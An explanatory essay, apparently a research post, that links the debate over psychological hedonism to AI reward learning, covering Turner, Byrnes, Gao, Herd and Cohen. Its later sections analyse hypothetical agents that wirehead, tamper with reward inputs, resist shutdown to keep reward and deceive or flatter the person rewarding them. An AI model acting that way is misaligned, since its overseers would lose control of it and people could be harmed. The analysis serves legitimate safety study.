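Even if all the hedonistic explanations fail, people may help for reasons other than concern for others. A participant may have taken Elaine's place because she thought it was fair, and upholding fairness may be one of her ultimate aims. Batson calls this motive *principlism* and admitted in 2011 that there was no clear evidence for or against it. The Encyclopedia adds that people may have ultimate desires to follow many other norms they have picked up from their culture. The rule against profiting from other people's pain may be one of these norms.

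Some helping may not come from an ultimate desire. Filip Gęsiarz and Molly Crockett argued in 2015 that people sometimes help out of habit, because helping has been rewarded in the past, or through innate reactions produced by evolution. Both explanations count against altruism as well as hedonism, because a person who helps in these ways isn't aiming at anyone's good, including her own.

Studies of small children raise the same problem. Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello found that 18-month-olds will cross a room to pick up a clothes peg that an adult has dropped, even if they have to stop playing with a new toy. The children may want to help, or may be repeating something that adults have smiled at before. In one experiment, though, toddlers who received a reward for helping became less inclined to help, which we would not expect if they had been helping only for rewards.

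### The warm glow of giving

Economists have studied these questions through charity. In 1990 James Andreoni proposed that a donor cares about her spending on herself (x), the total the charity receives (G) and her own gift (g). A *pure altruist* cares only about x and G, so she doesn't mind who pays. Andreoni called the additional benefit a donor gets from g the *warm glow* of giving, and he called someone who cares about both G and g an *impure altruist*.

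The difference shows up when the government taxes donors and passes the money to the charity. Suppose that a woman with $100 is a food bank's only donor, and that her preferences are

U = ln x + a ln G + b ln g, with a + b = 1

The weight a measures how much she cares about the food bank's total, and b measures how much she cares about her own gift. Without a tax, G equals g, and she gives $50 whatever a and b are. Now suppose the government taxes her $20 and gives it to the food bank.

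| Type of donor | Her gift after the tax | What the food bank receives |
|---|---|---|
| Pure altruist (a = 1, b = 0) | $30 | $50 |
| Impure altruist (a = b = 0.5) | $36 | $56 |
| Warm glow only (a = 0, b = 1) | $40 | $60 |

The pure altruist cuts her gift by the full $20, because her tax already covers that part of what she would have given. Economists call this complete *crowding out*. The impure altruist cuts hers by about $14, or 70% of the tax, because she gets less of a glow from a smaller gift.

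Experiments usually find partial crowding out. Andreoni measured about 72% in a 1993 experiment. In 1998, Gary Bolton and Elena Katok let people give money to an anonymous partner. In one version the giver started with $18 and the partner with $2, and in the other they started with $15 and $5. Givers who cared only about the final division should have given $3 less in the second version, and the actual difference was about 74% of that. But the wording matters a great deal. In 2005, Catherine Eckel, Philip Grossman and Rachel Johnston found that crowding out was nearly complete when they told participants that the charity's money came from a tax on them, and close to zero when they presented the same amounts as starting balances.

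Crumpler and Grossman isolated the warm glow in 2008 by ensuring that participants' gifts could not change the total a charity received. Whatever a participant gave, the experimenters gave that much less. More than half of the participants gave anyway, and the average gift was about a fifth of their money.

People evidently care about giving as well as about what their gifts achieve, but this alone isn't evidence for hedonism. In Andreoni's model, g stands for anything that makes a person value her own gift. She may want to feel good, to do her fair share, or to be the one who helps. Stich and his colleagues concluded that it is unclear whether desires of this last type count as self-interested. Even if the donor does want to feel good, Butler would ask why giving to a food bank produces that feeling when throwing the money into a river doesn't.

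Brain scans support the idea that donors also care about the result. William Harbaugh, Ulrich Mayr and Daniel Burghart (2007) gave 19 women $100 each and scanned them while money moved from their accounts to a food bank. Some transfers were compulsory, like a tax, and others were voluntary. Brain areas associated with reward, including the nucleus accumbens, became more active when the food bank gained money, even when the transfer was compulsory. They were more active still when the transfer was voluntary. Women whose reward areas responded strongly to the food bank's gains, compared with their own gains, gave more often when they had the choice.

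The response to compulsory transfers is hard to explain as pride in one's own generosity. It suggests that the food bank's gain was rewarding in itself, as we would expect if the women already wanted people to have food. But the brain activity, like that in other scans of people giving, doesn't show that a woman gave in order to feel good.

Choosing can also be unpleasant. *Welfare and the Act of Choosing* (Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky, 2024) discusses a hypothetical woman, Norma, who always splits money equally with her friend because she would feel guilty otherwise, but secretly wishes someone else would decide and give her all of it. In the paper's online experiment, participants divided money with a partner, or a computer did it for them. The researchers estimated how good each outcome was for participants from the feelings they expected to have. The same division was worth more to participants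 when the computer had chosen it, especially if it was unfair to the partner. Some generosity is therefore probably an attempt to avoid guilt, and we would overestimate Norma's concern for her friend if we looked only at what she gave.

### Do people choose what they expect to make them happier?

A direct way to test hedonism is to ask people which of two options would make them happier and which they would choose. Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz and their colleagues did this in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?* (2012). In one scenario, people compared a job that paid $80,000 a year and left time for seven and a half hours of sleep a night with one that paid $140,000 but left time for only six.

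Across the scenarios, people chose the option they expected to bring them more happiness or satisfaction about 83% of the time. A hedonist would expect this, but so would Butler, since people generally expect to be happier if they get what they want. The other 17% of choices are more informative. Some must have been careless, but carelessness alone would produce about as many mistakes in each direction, and the researchers found a pattern. For example, people were more likely to choose the higher salary than to predict that it would make them happier. Even after the researchers controlled for people's predictions of their own happiness, choices also depended on which option people thought would give them more purpose, control over their lives or social status, and on which they thought would make their families happier.

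These were imaginary choices, but Bernheim and colleagues found something similar when money was at stake. Expected happiness and satisfaction did not fully predict people's choices, and other anticipated feelings helped to predict them. A hedonist can accept this by saying that pleasure includes more than people mean by "happiness", such as the absence of guilt. The reply is less convincing for the person who takes a job mainly because it would make her family happier, unless she is motivated entirely by her own pleasure in their happiness.

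### A pleasant thought and the thought of pleasure

Some philosophers have tried to keep the appeal of hedonism without claiming that everyone seeks future pleasure. They suggest that we are moved by a present feeling, such as a mother's horror at the thought of her son's death. One of them, Moritz Schlick, distinguished in the 1930s between the idea of a pleasant state, such as one's own future relief, and a pleasant idea of a state, which can be about anything.

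Carolyn Morillo developed a related view in *The Reward Event and Motivation* (1990), drawing on the brain-stimulation experiments that Olds began. She argued that a single type of event in the brain's reward system, which she identified with pleasure or satisfaction, gives everything else its power to attract us. On her view, a person may think only of her friend and want only to help him, but the thought moves her because of its connection with this event. Morillo was inclined to bet that this was true, though she did not claim that science had proved it. She wanted philosophers to treat it as an empirical question instead of dismissing it with Butler's arguments.

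Her theory depends on pleasure and the reward signal being the same thing. Berridge's work on wanting and liking makes this doubtful, since pleasure can't be what attracts people to a drug they hardly enjoy.

Timothy Schroeder drew a different lesson from the same neuroscience in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004). On his theory, wanting something for its own sake consists in the brain treating it as a reward, which means that representing it as having happened contributes to the signal that drives learning. Every desire therefore involves the reward signal, but hardly any desire has that signal as its object. A mother's ultimate desire for her son's safety, for example, consists largely in her brain responding in this way to the information that he is safe. Schroeder regards pleasure as a sense that one's desires are being satisfied better than expected, so the mother's pleasure results from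 her desire for her son's safety rather than explaining it.

Desire and learning may not be as closely connected as Schroeder claims. We can imagine someone with brain damage who no longer learns from reward but still wants to see her children, and Schroeder would have difficulty explaining this. But his theory at least shows that even if reward helps produce our desires, we can desire almost anything.

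### What a good feeling is about

Carruthers approaches the problem through *valence*, his word for the pleasant or unpleasant side of emotions, desires and moods. (Byrnes uses the same word for the brain's rating of a thought.) When a hungry person imagines eating an apple, the thought has positive valence. Carruthers asks what information this valence gives the rest of her mind.

According to one theory, valence works like an instruction to get more of this experience. If that is right and all decisions depend on valence, as some scientists believe, a kind of hedonism follows. A person eats an apple to have certain experiences, and a mother rescues her son for the same reason. On Carruthers' preferred theory, valence represents the apple itself as good. It resembles the rough impression that one crowd is larger than another, which is about the crowds and needs no concept of number. The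 hungry person then goes after the apple because it seems good to her.

Carruthers thinks his theory explains learning more simply. If an apple turns out to be better than expected, the brain raises the value it has stored for apples, and it needs no additional instruction about experiences. He also points out that people can't help staring at a horrible accident. If the unpleasantness were an instruction to have less of the experience, they should look away. Their staring makes sense if the unpleasantness represents the accident as bad, since bad things are important to know about.

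His third argument is that an instruction to act should involve the brain areas that plan movements, whereas the brain seems to process valence elsewhere. This argument is weaker, because a very general instruction needn't be located near the areas that control particular movements. He grants that some psychologists describe people as choosing between imagined future experiences, but he thinks they could describe their findings just as well in terms of how good the imagined events seem.

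For Carruthers, valence represents *adaptive value*, or roughly what has helped organisms to survive and reproduce. This doesn't make all motives self-interested, because a person isn't thinking about reproduction when an apple seems good to her, and learning can attach valence to things that don't benefit her at all. When a soldier finds the thought of his friends' survival good enough to die for, his brain may be misrepresenting the adaptive value of their survival, but their survival is still what attracts him.

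### Which versions of hedonism remain

The form of psychological hedonism that people most naturally have in mind, that we always choose what we expect to be most pleasant, is almost certainly false. People sometimes say they would choose the option they expect to make them less happy, and many say they would refuse an experience machine even when they accept that life in it would be more enjoyable. A hedonist can explain some of these answers as mistakes or failures of imagination, but probably not all of them.

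Claims that people help only to get a particular benefit, such as relief from distress or the approval of others, are easier to test and have done badly as general explanations of why people help. They may still be true of many individual acts, such as Norma's equal splits and perhaps a passenger comforting a crying baby.

A hedonist can fall back on the claim that every helper unconsciously expects some pleasure or relief, which may differ from case to case. As Cialdini's objection shows, Batson has not refuted this. It could be tested if hedonists said in advance which pleasure motivated people and what they would do without it. If hedonists name the pleasure only after seeing what someone did, no experiment could count against them. Their claim would have fit the results equally well if most of the students who felt for Elaine had left.

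The view that pleasant or unpleasant thoughts move us to act is compatible with nearly all of the evidence, although the research on wanting and liking counts against the claim that only pleasure moves us. But this view is not psychological hedonism in the usual sense, because it allows the mother's ultimate aim to be her son's safety.

The same goes for Garson's reinforcement hedonism, on which pleasure sustains our desires, and for Silverstein's similar account of why people want contact with reality. Gualtiero Piccinini and Armin Schulz suggested in 2019 that if a person learns through reward to desire someone else's good, her desire is still altruistic, but only in a "non-classical" way, since she has it only because it once benefited her. They reserve "classical" altruism for desires without that history, such as an innate concern for unrelated members of one's group. The distinction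 matters to someone who thinks altruism must have no selfish origin, but it makes no difference to what the person is trying to achieve when she helps.

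## Why a mind trained by reward may not aim at reward

If past benefits can teach someone to want another person's good for its own sake, then reward can train a mind without becoming its goal. Turner makes the same argument about artificial agents in *Reward is not the optimization target*. The argument is easier to check for artificial agents than for people, because programmers write the rule by which reward changes the agent.

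### What the update rule does with reward

Turner's argument concerns *policy-gradient* methods, which adjust an agent's policy directly. The policy is a network with many adjustable numbers, its weights, which we can write together as θ (theta). In situation s it takes action a with probability π(a | s), which depends on θ. REINFORCE, the simplest of these methods, lets the agent act, adds up the reward that follows, and then changes the weights:

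θ ← θ + αG ∇log π(a | s)

The term ∇log π(a | s) is the change in the weights that would make the same action more likely in the same situation. G is the return that followed the action, and α is the learning rate. The rule makes the agent more likely to repeat an action in similar situations, in proportion to the reward that followed it. Programmers usually subtract an average return from G, so that actions with worse results than usual become less likely.

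Suppose a robot sees some trash and can either pick it up or ignore it. The robot has a single weight, θ = 0, and picks up the trash with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ), which is 50%. It picks up the trash and receives a reward of 1. With a learning rate of α = 1, the weight rises to 0.5 and the probability to 62%. A second rewarded pick-up raises the probability to 71%.

Reward appears in this calculation only as a multiplier that sets how much the weight changes. The robot doesn't observe the reward unless its designers add it to the inputs, and the rule doesn't require the robot to have any concept of reward. If someone now switches off both the training and the reward, the robot will still pick up trash 71% of the time.

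Turner originally wrote that reward strengthens the computations that came before it. In November 2022 he corrected this, because it isn't true of policy-gradient methods in general, to say that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. In September 2023 he added that his argument is about *model-free* policy-gradient methods, which don't plan. REINFORCE and the more elaborate PPO are both methods of this kind. Turner also admits that he is speculating when he describes a network's "thoughts" in English.

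### Would the robot want the button?

Suppose that a trainer rewards the robot by pressing a button, and the robot eventually works out what the button does. *Reward is not the optimization target* asks why the robot would want to seize the button. Pressing it would make the robot more likely to press it again, but so far training has strengthened only its tendencies to find trash and put it away, and these give it no reason to want that change.

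One might object that early in training the robot could also have thought "putting trash away leads to reward", and that reward would have strengthened this thought too. Turner answers that if the trash was in a blue room, the same is true of the thought "putting trash away leads to seeing a blue wall", yet nobody expects the robot to end up caring about blue walls. This answer is good for a robot that does one job but weaker for an agent that trains on many, because the walls change from job to job while the reward stays the same. Turner grants that if an agent learns both to solve mazes and to write sonnets, thinking about reward might help with both and so be strengthened each time. He also says he had not yet analysed what happens when training starts from a language model.

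Mathematical proofs show that some RL algorithms end up with a policy that maximises return, but Turner points out that these proofs need conditions that don't hold in the real world. In one of these algorithms, the value of a very rewarding situation spreads back to every situation from which the agent could reach it. If cocaine were rewarding enough, such an agent would cross the world to get it without ever having chosen to try it. But an agent that learns from experience has to find the cocaine first, and one that tried every possible action to make sure it missed nothing would soon destroy itself.

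In a comment on *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano objected that an agent with a sophisticated understanding of the world will usually get more reward by choosing actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task. He therefore expects training to favour reward-seeking agents over time. His argument requires that the actions that earn the most reward during training differ at least slightly from those that best complete the task. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, argued that they nearly always do. For example, if people rate an agent's work, it can usually earn slightly more reward by working out what the raters will like. Byrnes agreed that this favours reward-seeking if all else is equal, but replied that other features of training can favour a policy that earns slightly less reward.

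### Judging plans by present values

The trash robot doesn't plan, but people do. A planner needs a way to rate the outcomes she predicts. She could rate them by the reward she expects, or by the learned values she has when she chooses.

Suppose a mother could either continue her ordinary life, in which her children thrive, or have an electrode stimulate her brain all day.

| | Her children thrive | Being stimulated |
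|---|---|---|
| Future reward | 50 | 1,000 |
| Her present learned value | 10 | 1 |
| Her learned value after one exposure | 10 | 12 |

A reward optimiser would compare the numbers in the first row and take the electrode. A planner who judges by her present values compares those in the second row and refuses, even if she knows the numbers in the first. Suppose someone then stimulates her once. The prediction error is 1,000 − 1 = 999, so a learning rate of only 0.011 raises the value of being stimulated to about 12, and next time she chooses the electrode. She has learned nothing new about how much reward it gives, and she values her children as much as before.

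The same mechanism therefore produces both refusal and addiction. It can also explain why people avoid a first dose they expect to enjoy. If the mother foresees that one exposure would change her mind, she judges that future by her current values and sees that her children would be neglected. Turner thinks people usually don't wirehead for the same reason. They have come to care about things like dogs and don't want to become people who no longer care about them.

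However, learned values are estimates of return, and an accurate estimate for the electrode would be 1,000, so one could say that the mother is trying to maximise reward and has made a bad estimate. In that case, she should correct her estimate as soon as she believes a reliable report that the electrode gives 1,000. Byrnes claims that people don't do this. Taking cocaine can make people addicted to it, but he has never taken it, and the thought of doing so hardly moves him even though he is confident that it would give him very intense feelings.

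In one thought experiment, two planners each have a box that scores every outcome. The first judges her plans by predicting the number the box will show, so she will like the idea of tampering with it so that it always shows the maximum. The second scores her plans with the box as it is now. If it gives points for thriving children and none for tampered boxes, she has no reason to tamper with it. Byrnes thinks that people are like the second planner, except that experience gradually changes how their box works.

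### How a reward concept could gain value

In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes describes this arrangement as a planner with desires and a demon that can edit them. The demon stands for learning from prediction errors. Without understanding the world, it follows rules of thumb, such as giving the credit to whatever the planner is thinking about at the time. In Byrnes's view, the planner and the demon together make up a reward-maximising agent, but the planner alone generally isn't trying to maximise reward.

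She could come to desire reward if she had the concept of it and the demon gave that concept some of the credit. Byrnes sees three reasons why it might get little. First, if credit goes mainly to what comes just before an unexpected reward, the reward itself comes slightly too late. Second, the brain may tend to credit simple sensory features over abstract ideas. The third reason is a rule he calls "finders keepers". A child learns that candy predicts certain rewards, and years later learns that certain signals in her brain predict them too. By then candy already predicts them well, so the demon has no error to correct and the idea of brain signals gets no credit. Researchers found this effect, called blocking, in rats.

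Byrnes distinguishes a strong wireheading drive, in which an agent cares only about reward, from a weak one, in which it wants more reward if nothing else is at stake. He argues that an agent avoids the strong drive if it has ever come to value anything besides reward. The weak drive is much harder to avoid, and he thinks almost everyone has something like it, because people like to feel good. But the distinction matters less than it seems, because an agent can care about other things and still choose reward. In the table, the mother still cares about her children after one exposure but takes the electrode anyway.

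One critic asked Byrnes why an agent's desires should settle on the right thing. Suppose a red button is connected to a wire, and an agent gets reward whenever someone presses the button. A stupid agent might be content with videos of the button, a cleverer one would want the real button pressed, and an even cleverer one might realise that only the wire matters. Byrnes replied that the agent would soon lose interest in the videos because no reward follows them. Understanding the wire would not make the agent want to short-circuit it, though doing so once would probably get it addicted. His reply works better for the videos than for the wire, because an agent that experiments a lot may well short-circuit the wire by accident. The critic suspected that people care about real things because they evolved to, not because they learn to from reward.

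People sometimes object to having their desires changed. Byrnes wouldn't mind if he stopped preferring chocolate ice cream to strawberry, but he would mind very much if his brain gradually made him stop loving his children. A planner who knows that future rewards can change her desires may therefore try to protect some of them, for instance by avoiding a drug.

### Approval reward

People also take pride in some of their desires and are ashamed of others. Byrnes explains this by an innate *approval reward*. We find it rewarding when people we like or admire seem pleased with us, and unpleasant when they seem displeased. Imagining their reaction produces a fainter version of the same reward, and he suspects many people do this thousands of times a day without noticing. As a result, the desires people regard as truly their own tend to be the ones their friends and heroes would admire.

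This could make refusal more stable than the table suggests. Suppose the mother's pride in being a reliable parent adds 3 to the value of her ordinary life. That life then scores 13, and she turns down the electrode even after one exposure has raised its value to 12. Byrnes explains saving for a car in the same way. The saver usually feels proud of her plan from the first day, so she is not simply accepting something unpleasant now for a reward in three months.

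If the mother were aiming at reward, she would weigh a moment's pride against the electrode's 1,000 units and take the electrode. So a hedonist can't explain her refusal by saying that she refuses for the sake of her pride. In Byrnes's account, pride makes the thought of refusing more attractive, and she can still be thinking about her children.

The evidence for approval reward is thin. Byrnes locates it in small groups of brain cells that nobody has yet identified. One reader complained that a theory that uses social approval to explain saving for a car could explain almost anything, and that it was unclear what the theory predicts that its rivals don't. Seeing whether people still help in secret is a weak test, because they can imagine approval when alone. Imagined approval could explain why students who felt empathy for the lonely Janet offered her their time even when nobody would have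 known if they had refused. But Byrnes thinks sociopaths have little or no approval reward. If so, they should feel less pride in refusing an electrode, and be more willing to accept one if they expect no other drawbacks.

Byrnes doubts that artificial agents would have anything similar unless their designers deliberately built it in. If a trainer presses a reward button whenever she sees a robot following the rules, Byrnes expects the robot to learn to want her to notice it following them. This is different from taking pride in following the rules when no one is watching.

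### Wireheading without a desire for reward

The AI researcher Leo Gao agrees that trained agents don't aim at reward as such, but denies that this makes wireheading unlikely. An agent's computer is part of the same world as the trash and the button, so "reward" could refer to the output of the program that calculates it, a number in memory, or even the state of one transistor. An agent could have any of these as its goal, but each is a fact about the world, just as trash being in the bin is. An agent might aim for a large number in one particular place in memory, and it would still be wireheading if it kept that goal after someone disconnected that place from its training.

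According to Gao, whether an agent ends up this way depends on how powerful the training algorithm is, how easy wireheading is, and what kinds of goal the algorithm tends to produce. The highest-scoring policies are those that take over the measurement, so an algorithm that was good enough at searching through policies would tend to find one.

Gao applies the same analysis to people, comparing the brain's reward circuitry to a training algorithm and the rest of the brain to the policy it trains. We identify with the policy, so its goals feel like ours. The circuitry is comparatively stupid and can't detect that an electrode offers reward until current flows through it. A person can foresee what the electrode would do to her and keep away. If she fails to foresee this, as people who become addicted often do, the circuitry changes what she wants.

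A commenter objected that even a very powerful algorithm can strengthen only what an agent does, so it can't reward wireheading that the agent never tries. Gao replied that this assumes a weak algorithm, and that a stronger one could choose which policies to try. He imagines reward circuitry that could plan a little and would subtly steer people towards addictive things before they noticed the danger. If he is right, people can refuse direct reward partly because their reward systems can't plan.

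### Do people maximise reward badly?

Seth Herd, who studied dopamine as a cognitive neuroscientist and now writes about AI safety, thinks that people do optimise for reward but are bad at it. He accepts that self-sacrifice and refusals of the experience machine look like counterexamples, but he thinks they happen because we estimate future reward by imagining a few striking outcomes and roughly averaging how rewarding each one seems. A mother considering the machine might picture her children crying (−90) and two scenes of bliss (+20 each). The average is about −17, so she refuses, even though the machine would give her decades of bliss.

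This is close to Byrnes's account of how people choose, but the two disagree about whether a low rating for the machine is a mistake that a more intelligent person would correct. Herd expects more rational and capable people to maximise reward more strictly, and thinks more sophisticated hedonists would plug in. On the other view, intelligence makes a person better at getting what she already values, so a brilliant mother should be better at protecting her children but no keener on the machine.

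Herd's explanation fits a machine that takes people away from their families. It fits less well with Weijers's survey, where 32% thought it best to stay outside even though everyone's family and friends had already plugged in. Herd could say that some other vivid image put them off, but if he can always find one afterwards, his view is as hard to test as the hedonist's claim that every helper unconsciously expects some pleasure.

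A critic told Herd that any link between intelligence and reward-seeking must be weak, since it is easy to find very capable people who give up pleasure for what they value. The critic had argued elsewhere that a strict hedonist must endure decades of effort for a distant future self. Anyone who can do that can evidently care about something besides her present pleasure, and nothing forces her to care about her future pleasure rather than her children or a cause.

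### Planners, and training that produces them

Herd also objects that Turner's argument doesn't apply to people, who make at least their important decisions by planning with a model of the world. The programmer Jacob Cannell raised a similar point in the comments on *Reward is not the optimization target*. Turner had described an agent that avoids a very rewarding blueberry because it foresees that eating the blueberry would change what it wants. Cannell replied that an agent which can foresee this can also foresee the extra reward, so it should eat the blueberry.

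The objection shows that the REINFORCE rule can't be applied directly to human decisions, and Turner in effect accepts that limit in his 2023 note. But the objection doesn't show that planners aim at reward. Cannell assumes that the agent rates its predictions by expected reward, whereas a planner who judges them by its current values could foresee the reward and still leave the blueberry alone. Cannell himself thinks that people's long-term planning aims mostly at gaining more control over their future, which often conflicts with pleasure.

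Some artificial planners do search for reward. AlphaGo, a program that learned to play the board game Go, chose moves partly by simulating games to the end and counting its wins, which earned it reward. But in those simulations, reward depended on the position on the board. AlphaGo could not simulate changing the reward number in its own memory, so we can't tell from its games whether it would have preferred reward without a win.

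Critics also point out that model-free training can produce an agent that plans for reward. One of them borrows an example from the neuroscientist Matthew Botvinick, in which a network repeatedly chooses between a left and a right lever. A simple network without memory learns to always choose the left lever, which gives reward. If the experimenter stops the training and moves the reward to the right lever, the network keeps choosing left and gets nothing, which fits Turner's description.

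If we give the network a memory and a record of its recent rewards, and swap the levers from time to time during training, it learns to track which lever pays. Even after training ends and its weights no longer change, it switches to the right lever after a few failures, perhaps five. Five might be enough if, for example, the good lever pays 80% of the time and the bad one 20%. Each failure is then four times as likely if the levers have been swapped, so five failures multiply the odds of a swap by 4⁵ = 1,024, which outweighs initial odds of 1,000 to 1 against.

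So we can't tell from the training rule alone what the trained agent will aim at. People are another example, since they can plan even though the evolution that produced them can't. However, the network with a memory may be using past rewards only as evidence about which lever is good. Its whole task is to pull that lever, so it never has to choose between the task and the reward.

Christiano thinks the brain does much more than search for behaviour that earns reward, and he doubts that reward learning alone can explain why people fear death or want their children to succeed. If he is right, people may fail to maximise reward because of something that a trained network lacks, so human behaviour is weak evidence about machines.

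### Observations that would favour each side

An ideal test would offer a safe, legal and lasting source of direct reward to people who had never tried one. If they became more willing to use it as soon as they believed accurate reports of how rewarding it was, this would support Herd. If the reports made little difference but trying it once made a large difference, this would support the view that people judge by their present values.

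If Herd is right, then among people who fully believe the description of an experience machine and are equally happy already, better reasoners should plug in more often. Turner and Byrnes give no reason to expect this. A study testing this prediction would have to measure whether people believed the description, because good reasoners may also be better at accepting a story's stipulations.

Researchers can stop training an artificial agent and then change where the reward comes from. Suppose they tell the trash robot, in a form it can use, that it will now earn reward for standing still. If it keeps collecting trash, it is behaving as Turner expects. If it stands still without further training, it is planning for reward, or at least for whatever it takes reward to be. To find out which, they could tell it that nothing in the place in memory where its rewards used to appear counts as reward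 any more, and then offer it a large number there.

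## Why capable reinforcement learning agents are expected to seek reward

Researchers who expect capable agents to seek reward usually have a planner in mind, such as a trash robot that would stand still as soon as it was told that standing still now earned reward. Turner's argument that reward need not become an agent's goal has little force against such an agent, because its designers built it to choose actions by predicted reward.

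### The idealised agent

The idealised agent learns a model of the world from everything it has done, observed and received, and then picks the plan with the highest predicted return. Since it can't be sure which model is right, it keeps many of them and gives each a probability:

value of a plan = Σ P(model) × (return the model predicts for the plan)

The sum includes every model that fits the agent's past. Suppose one model has a probability of 90% and predicts a return of 10 for opening a door, and another has a probability of 10% and predicts a return of 0. Opening the door then has an expected return of 9, and the agent will do it unless another plan has a higher one.

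The computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised the best-known version, AIXI. Its models are all the computer programs that would have produced its observations so far, and each extra binary digit in a program halves the program's weight. No real computer could run AIXI, but theorists use it to work out what agents might do as they become more capable.

This agent, unlike the mother who turned down the electrode, ranks its plans by the future reward it predicts, whatever its current learned values are.

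### An agent that can rewrite its own inputs

Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) gives agents modelled on AIXI a *delusion box*, a program that sits between the world and the agent's senses. The agent can rewrite this program, which at first passes everything on unchanged. An RL agent's reward, here a number between 0 and 1, arrives with its other observations, so the agent can program the box to replace every reward with 1.

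The agent should do this once it is confident enough that the box exists. Let p be the probability it gives to this, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects from honest work if the box does exist. Using the box is worth at least p per step. Honest work is worth at most pr̄ + (1 − p), if we generously assume that it would earn the full reward of 1 in a world without a box. Using the box is therefore better whenever

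p > 1 / (2 − r̄)

An agent that expects 0.5 from honest work will use the box by the time it is 67% sure that the box exists. One that expects 0.9 may wait until it is 91% sure.

AIXIjs, a program that runs simplified agents of this type in small grids, includes a world where one tile sets the agent's reward to the maximum. Suppose the maximum is 100 per step, the tile is ten steps away, and ordinary work earns 1 per step. Over the next 50 steps, working earns 50, while walking to the tile earns 40 × 100 = 4,000, even with no reward on the way. An agent that plans only five steps ahead keeps working, because none of its plans reaches the tile.

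Ring and Orseau argued that agents without a reward signal can have the same problem. An agent whose goal is to make certain observations can use the box to fake them, and an agent whose goal is to predict its observations correctly can use the box to give itself a predictable sequence. The exception was an agent that seeks knowledge, since it can't learn much about the outside world from a box it has programmed itself. They suggested that such an agent may be best suited to general AI. But an agent that seeks only knowledge has no reason to do what its designers want, and some of the most informative experiments might be very harmful.

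They then supposed that the environment could rewrite the agent's code. Once the box supplies the maximum reward, the main threat is that a change to the agent will make it stop using the box. In the special case they analysed, the best RL agent therefore behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive. They compared its use of the box to drug use, but noted that the agent, unlike a human user, can still reason and receive information about the world. It would also be unusually careful about its own safety, which people dependent on heroin often neglect.

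### When reward is evidence about the goal

Ring and Orseau assumed the agent had already learned about the box. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argued in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an advanced agent would work out something similar from ordinary experience. Cohen goes through the steps in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

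He imagines a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number from 0 to 1. This sets aside the problem of measuring goodness, so any remaining problem must have another cause. A camera films the box, a program reads the number, and the agent receives it as reward. The agent's designers hope it will learn to improve the world.

The agent has to work out what its reward depends on. The reward could equal the number on the box or the number the camera records. Since the two numbers have always been the same, the agent's past experience fits both hypotheses equally well.

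The agent can test these hypotheses by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward will match the number on the paper, because the reward depends on what the camera sees. The agent then has no reason to care about the box. No test could have favoured the box over the camera, since the agent learns about its goal only through the reward signal.

After the test, the plan with the highest return is to keep a 1 in front of the camera permanently. People would presumably object and switch the agent off, so the plan must also stop them from interfering. Any plan that raises the agent's chance of keeping the maximum reward, even from 99.9999% to 99.99999%, has a slightly higher expected return, even if it takes a great deal of energy. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes the result as a competition for resources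 that people would lose, leaving them without the energy to grow food.

Whether the agent would run the test depends on how far ahead it plans. Suppose it is 99% sure that reward follows the box, testing means giving up 1 unit of reward, and controlling the signal would gain it 0.3 units per step. The expected gain from testing is 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.003 units for each remaining step. The agent should therefore test with 1,000 steps left, when the expected gain is 3 units, but not with 100 steps left, when it is only 0.3.

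### Six assumptions and the objections to them

Cohen's argument rests on six assumptions, and he accepts that some of them could fail.

| Assumption | Objection |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as people do | An agent with a narrow job may do it well without any such hypotheses |
| It plans rationally under uncertainty and seeks useful information | Designers can build agents that don't, and Cohen has designed one |
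| It has no overwhelming initial bias towards the hypothesis that reward follows the world | In simple settings this bias may be natural |
| Testing the hypotheses is cheap | It is expensive for an agent that cares only about the next few rewards |
| Some course of action open to the agent would give it lasting control of its reward | A well-isolated agent may have no such action |
| It can beat less capable opponents when winning is possible | People may have other advanced agents on their side |

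The assumption about bias can fail in chess. The hypothesis "I get reward for winning" is far simpler than "I am running on a computer on Earth, and I get reward when that computer records a win". Cohen agrees that a chess program would ignore the longer hypothesis, which it could hardly test by moving pawns anyway. But an agent whose work already requires a detailed understanding of computers and cameras can add the hypothesis about its own camera with little extra complexity.

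One of the interviewers suggested covering the camera during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that the agent could then conclude that reward is whatever the camera sees, except when someone marks it as invalid. This hypothesis is slightly more complicated, and he thinks it would be worth investigating whether designers could make it so complicated that the agent never takes it seriously.

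When the interviewers also raised Turner's argument, Cohen described an agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games, with 50 attempts at each. To do well, it has to learn in the first few attempts what counts as success, so it must treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence about its goal. Every such observation has a physical cause that the agent might interfere with. Cohen thinks that saying a program wants to win at chess is the same as saying it is convinced that reward comes from winning. He prefers the second description because it draws attention to how strong a bias the program must have.

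Cohen's reply shows that a flexible agent needs evidence about its goals, but not that it will come to care about the evidence itself. A new employee watches her manager's reactions to find out what he wants, and it may never occur to her to fake them. In Cohen's terms, she is strongly biased towards the hypothesis that her goal is to do the work her manager wants. So Cohen and Turner disagree mainly about whether training tends to produce this bias in capable agents.

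Designers could also make an agent short-sighted. An agent that cares only about the next hour's reward probably can't take over the world in time. Cohen warns that it might still manage to break the clock that ends the hour, so designers should ask how long that would take. He also proposes a more elaborate design, which isolates the agent with the person who gives it reward and makes it care only about reward it receives before that person leaves. The agent might deceive or flatter that person, but it would gain nothing from what happens outside afterwards. The drawback is that the agent's work is useful only as far as that one person can understand it.

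Another of his designs is a pessimistic agent, which considers many models that fit its past experience and judges each plan by the model that predicts the least reward. For any drastic and unfamiliar plan, such as seizing control of its reward, some model will predict disaster, so the agent will avoid the plan, though it will presumably also avoid good ideas that nobody has tried.

Cohen doubts that other advanced agents would protect us from the most capable one, because if they also try to maximise reward, that agent can offer them maximum reward forever in return for staying out of the way. But this assumes that the other agents seek reward, which is what the argument was meant to show about advanced agents. An agent with a strong bias towards its assigned task would have no reason to accept the offer.

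### Tampering with the reward function or its input

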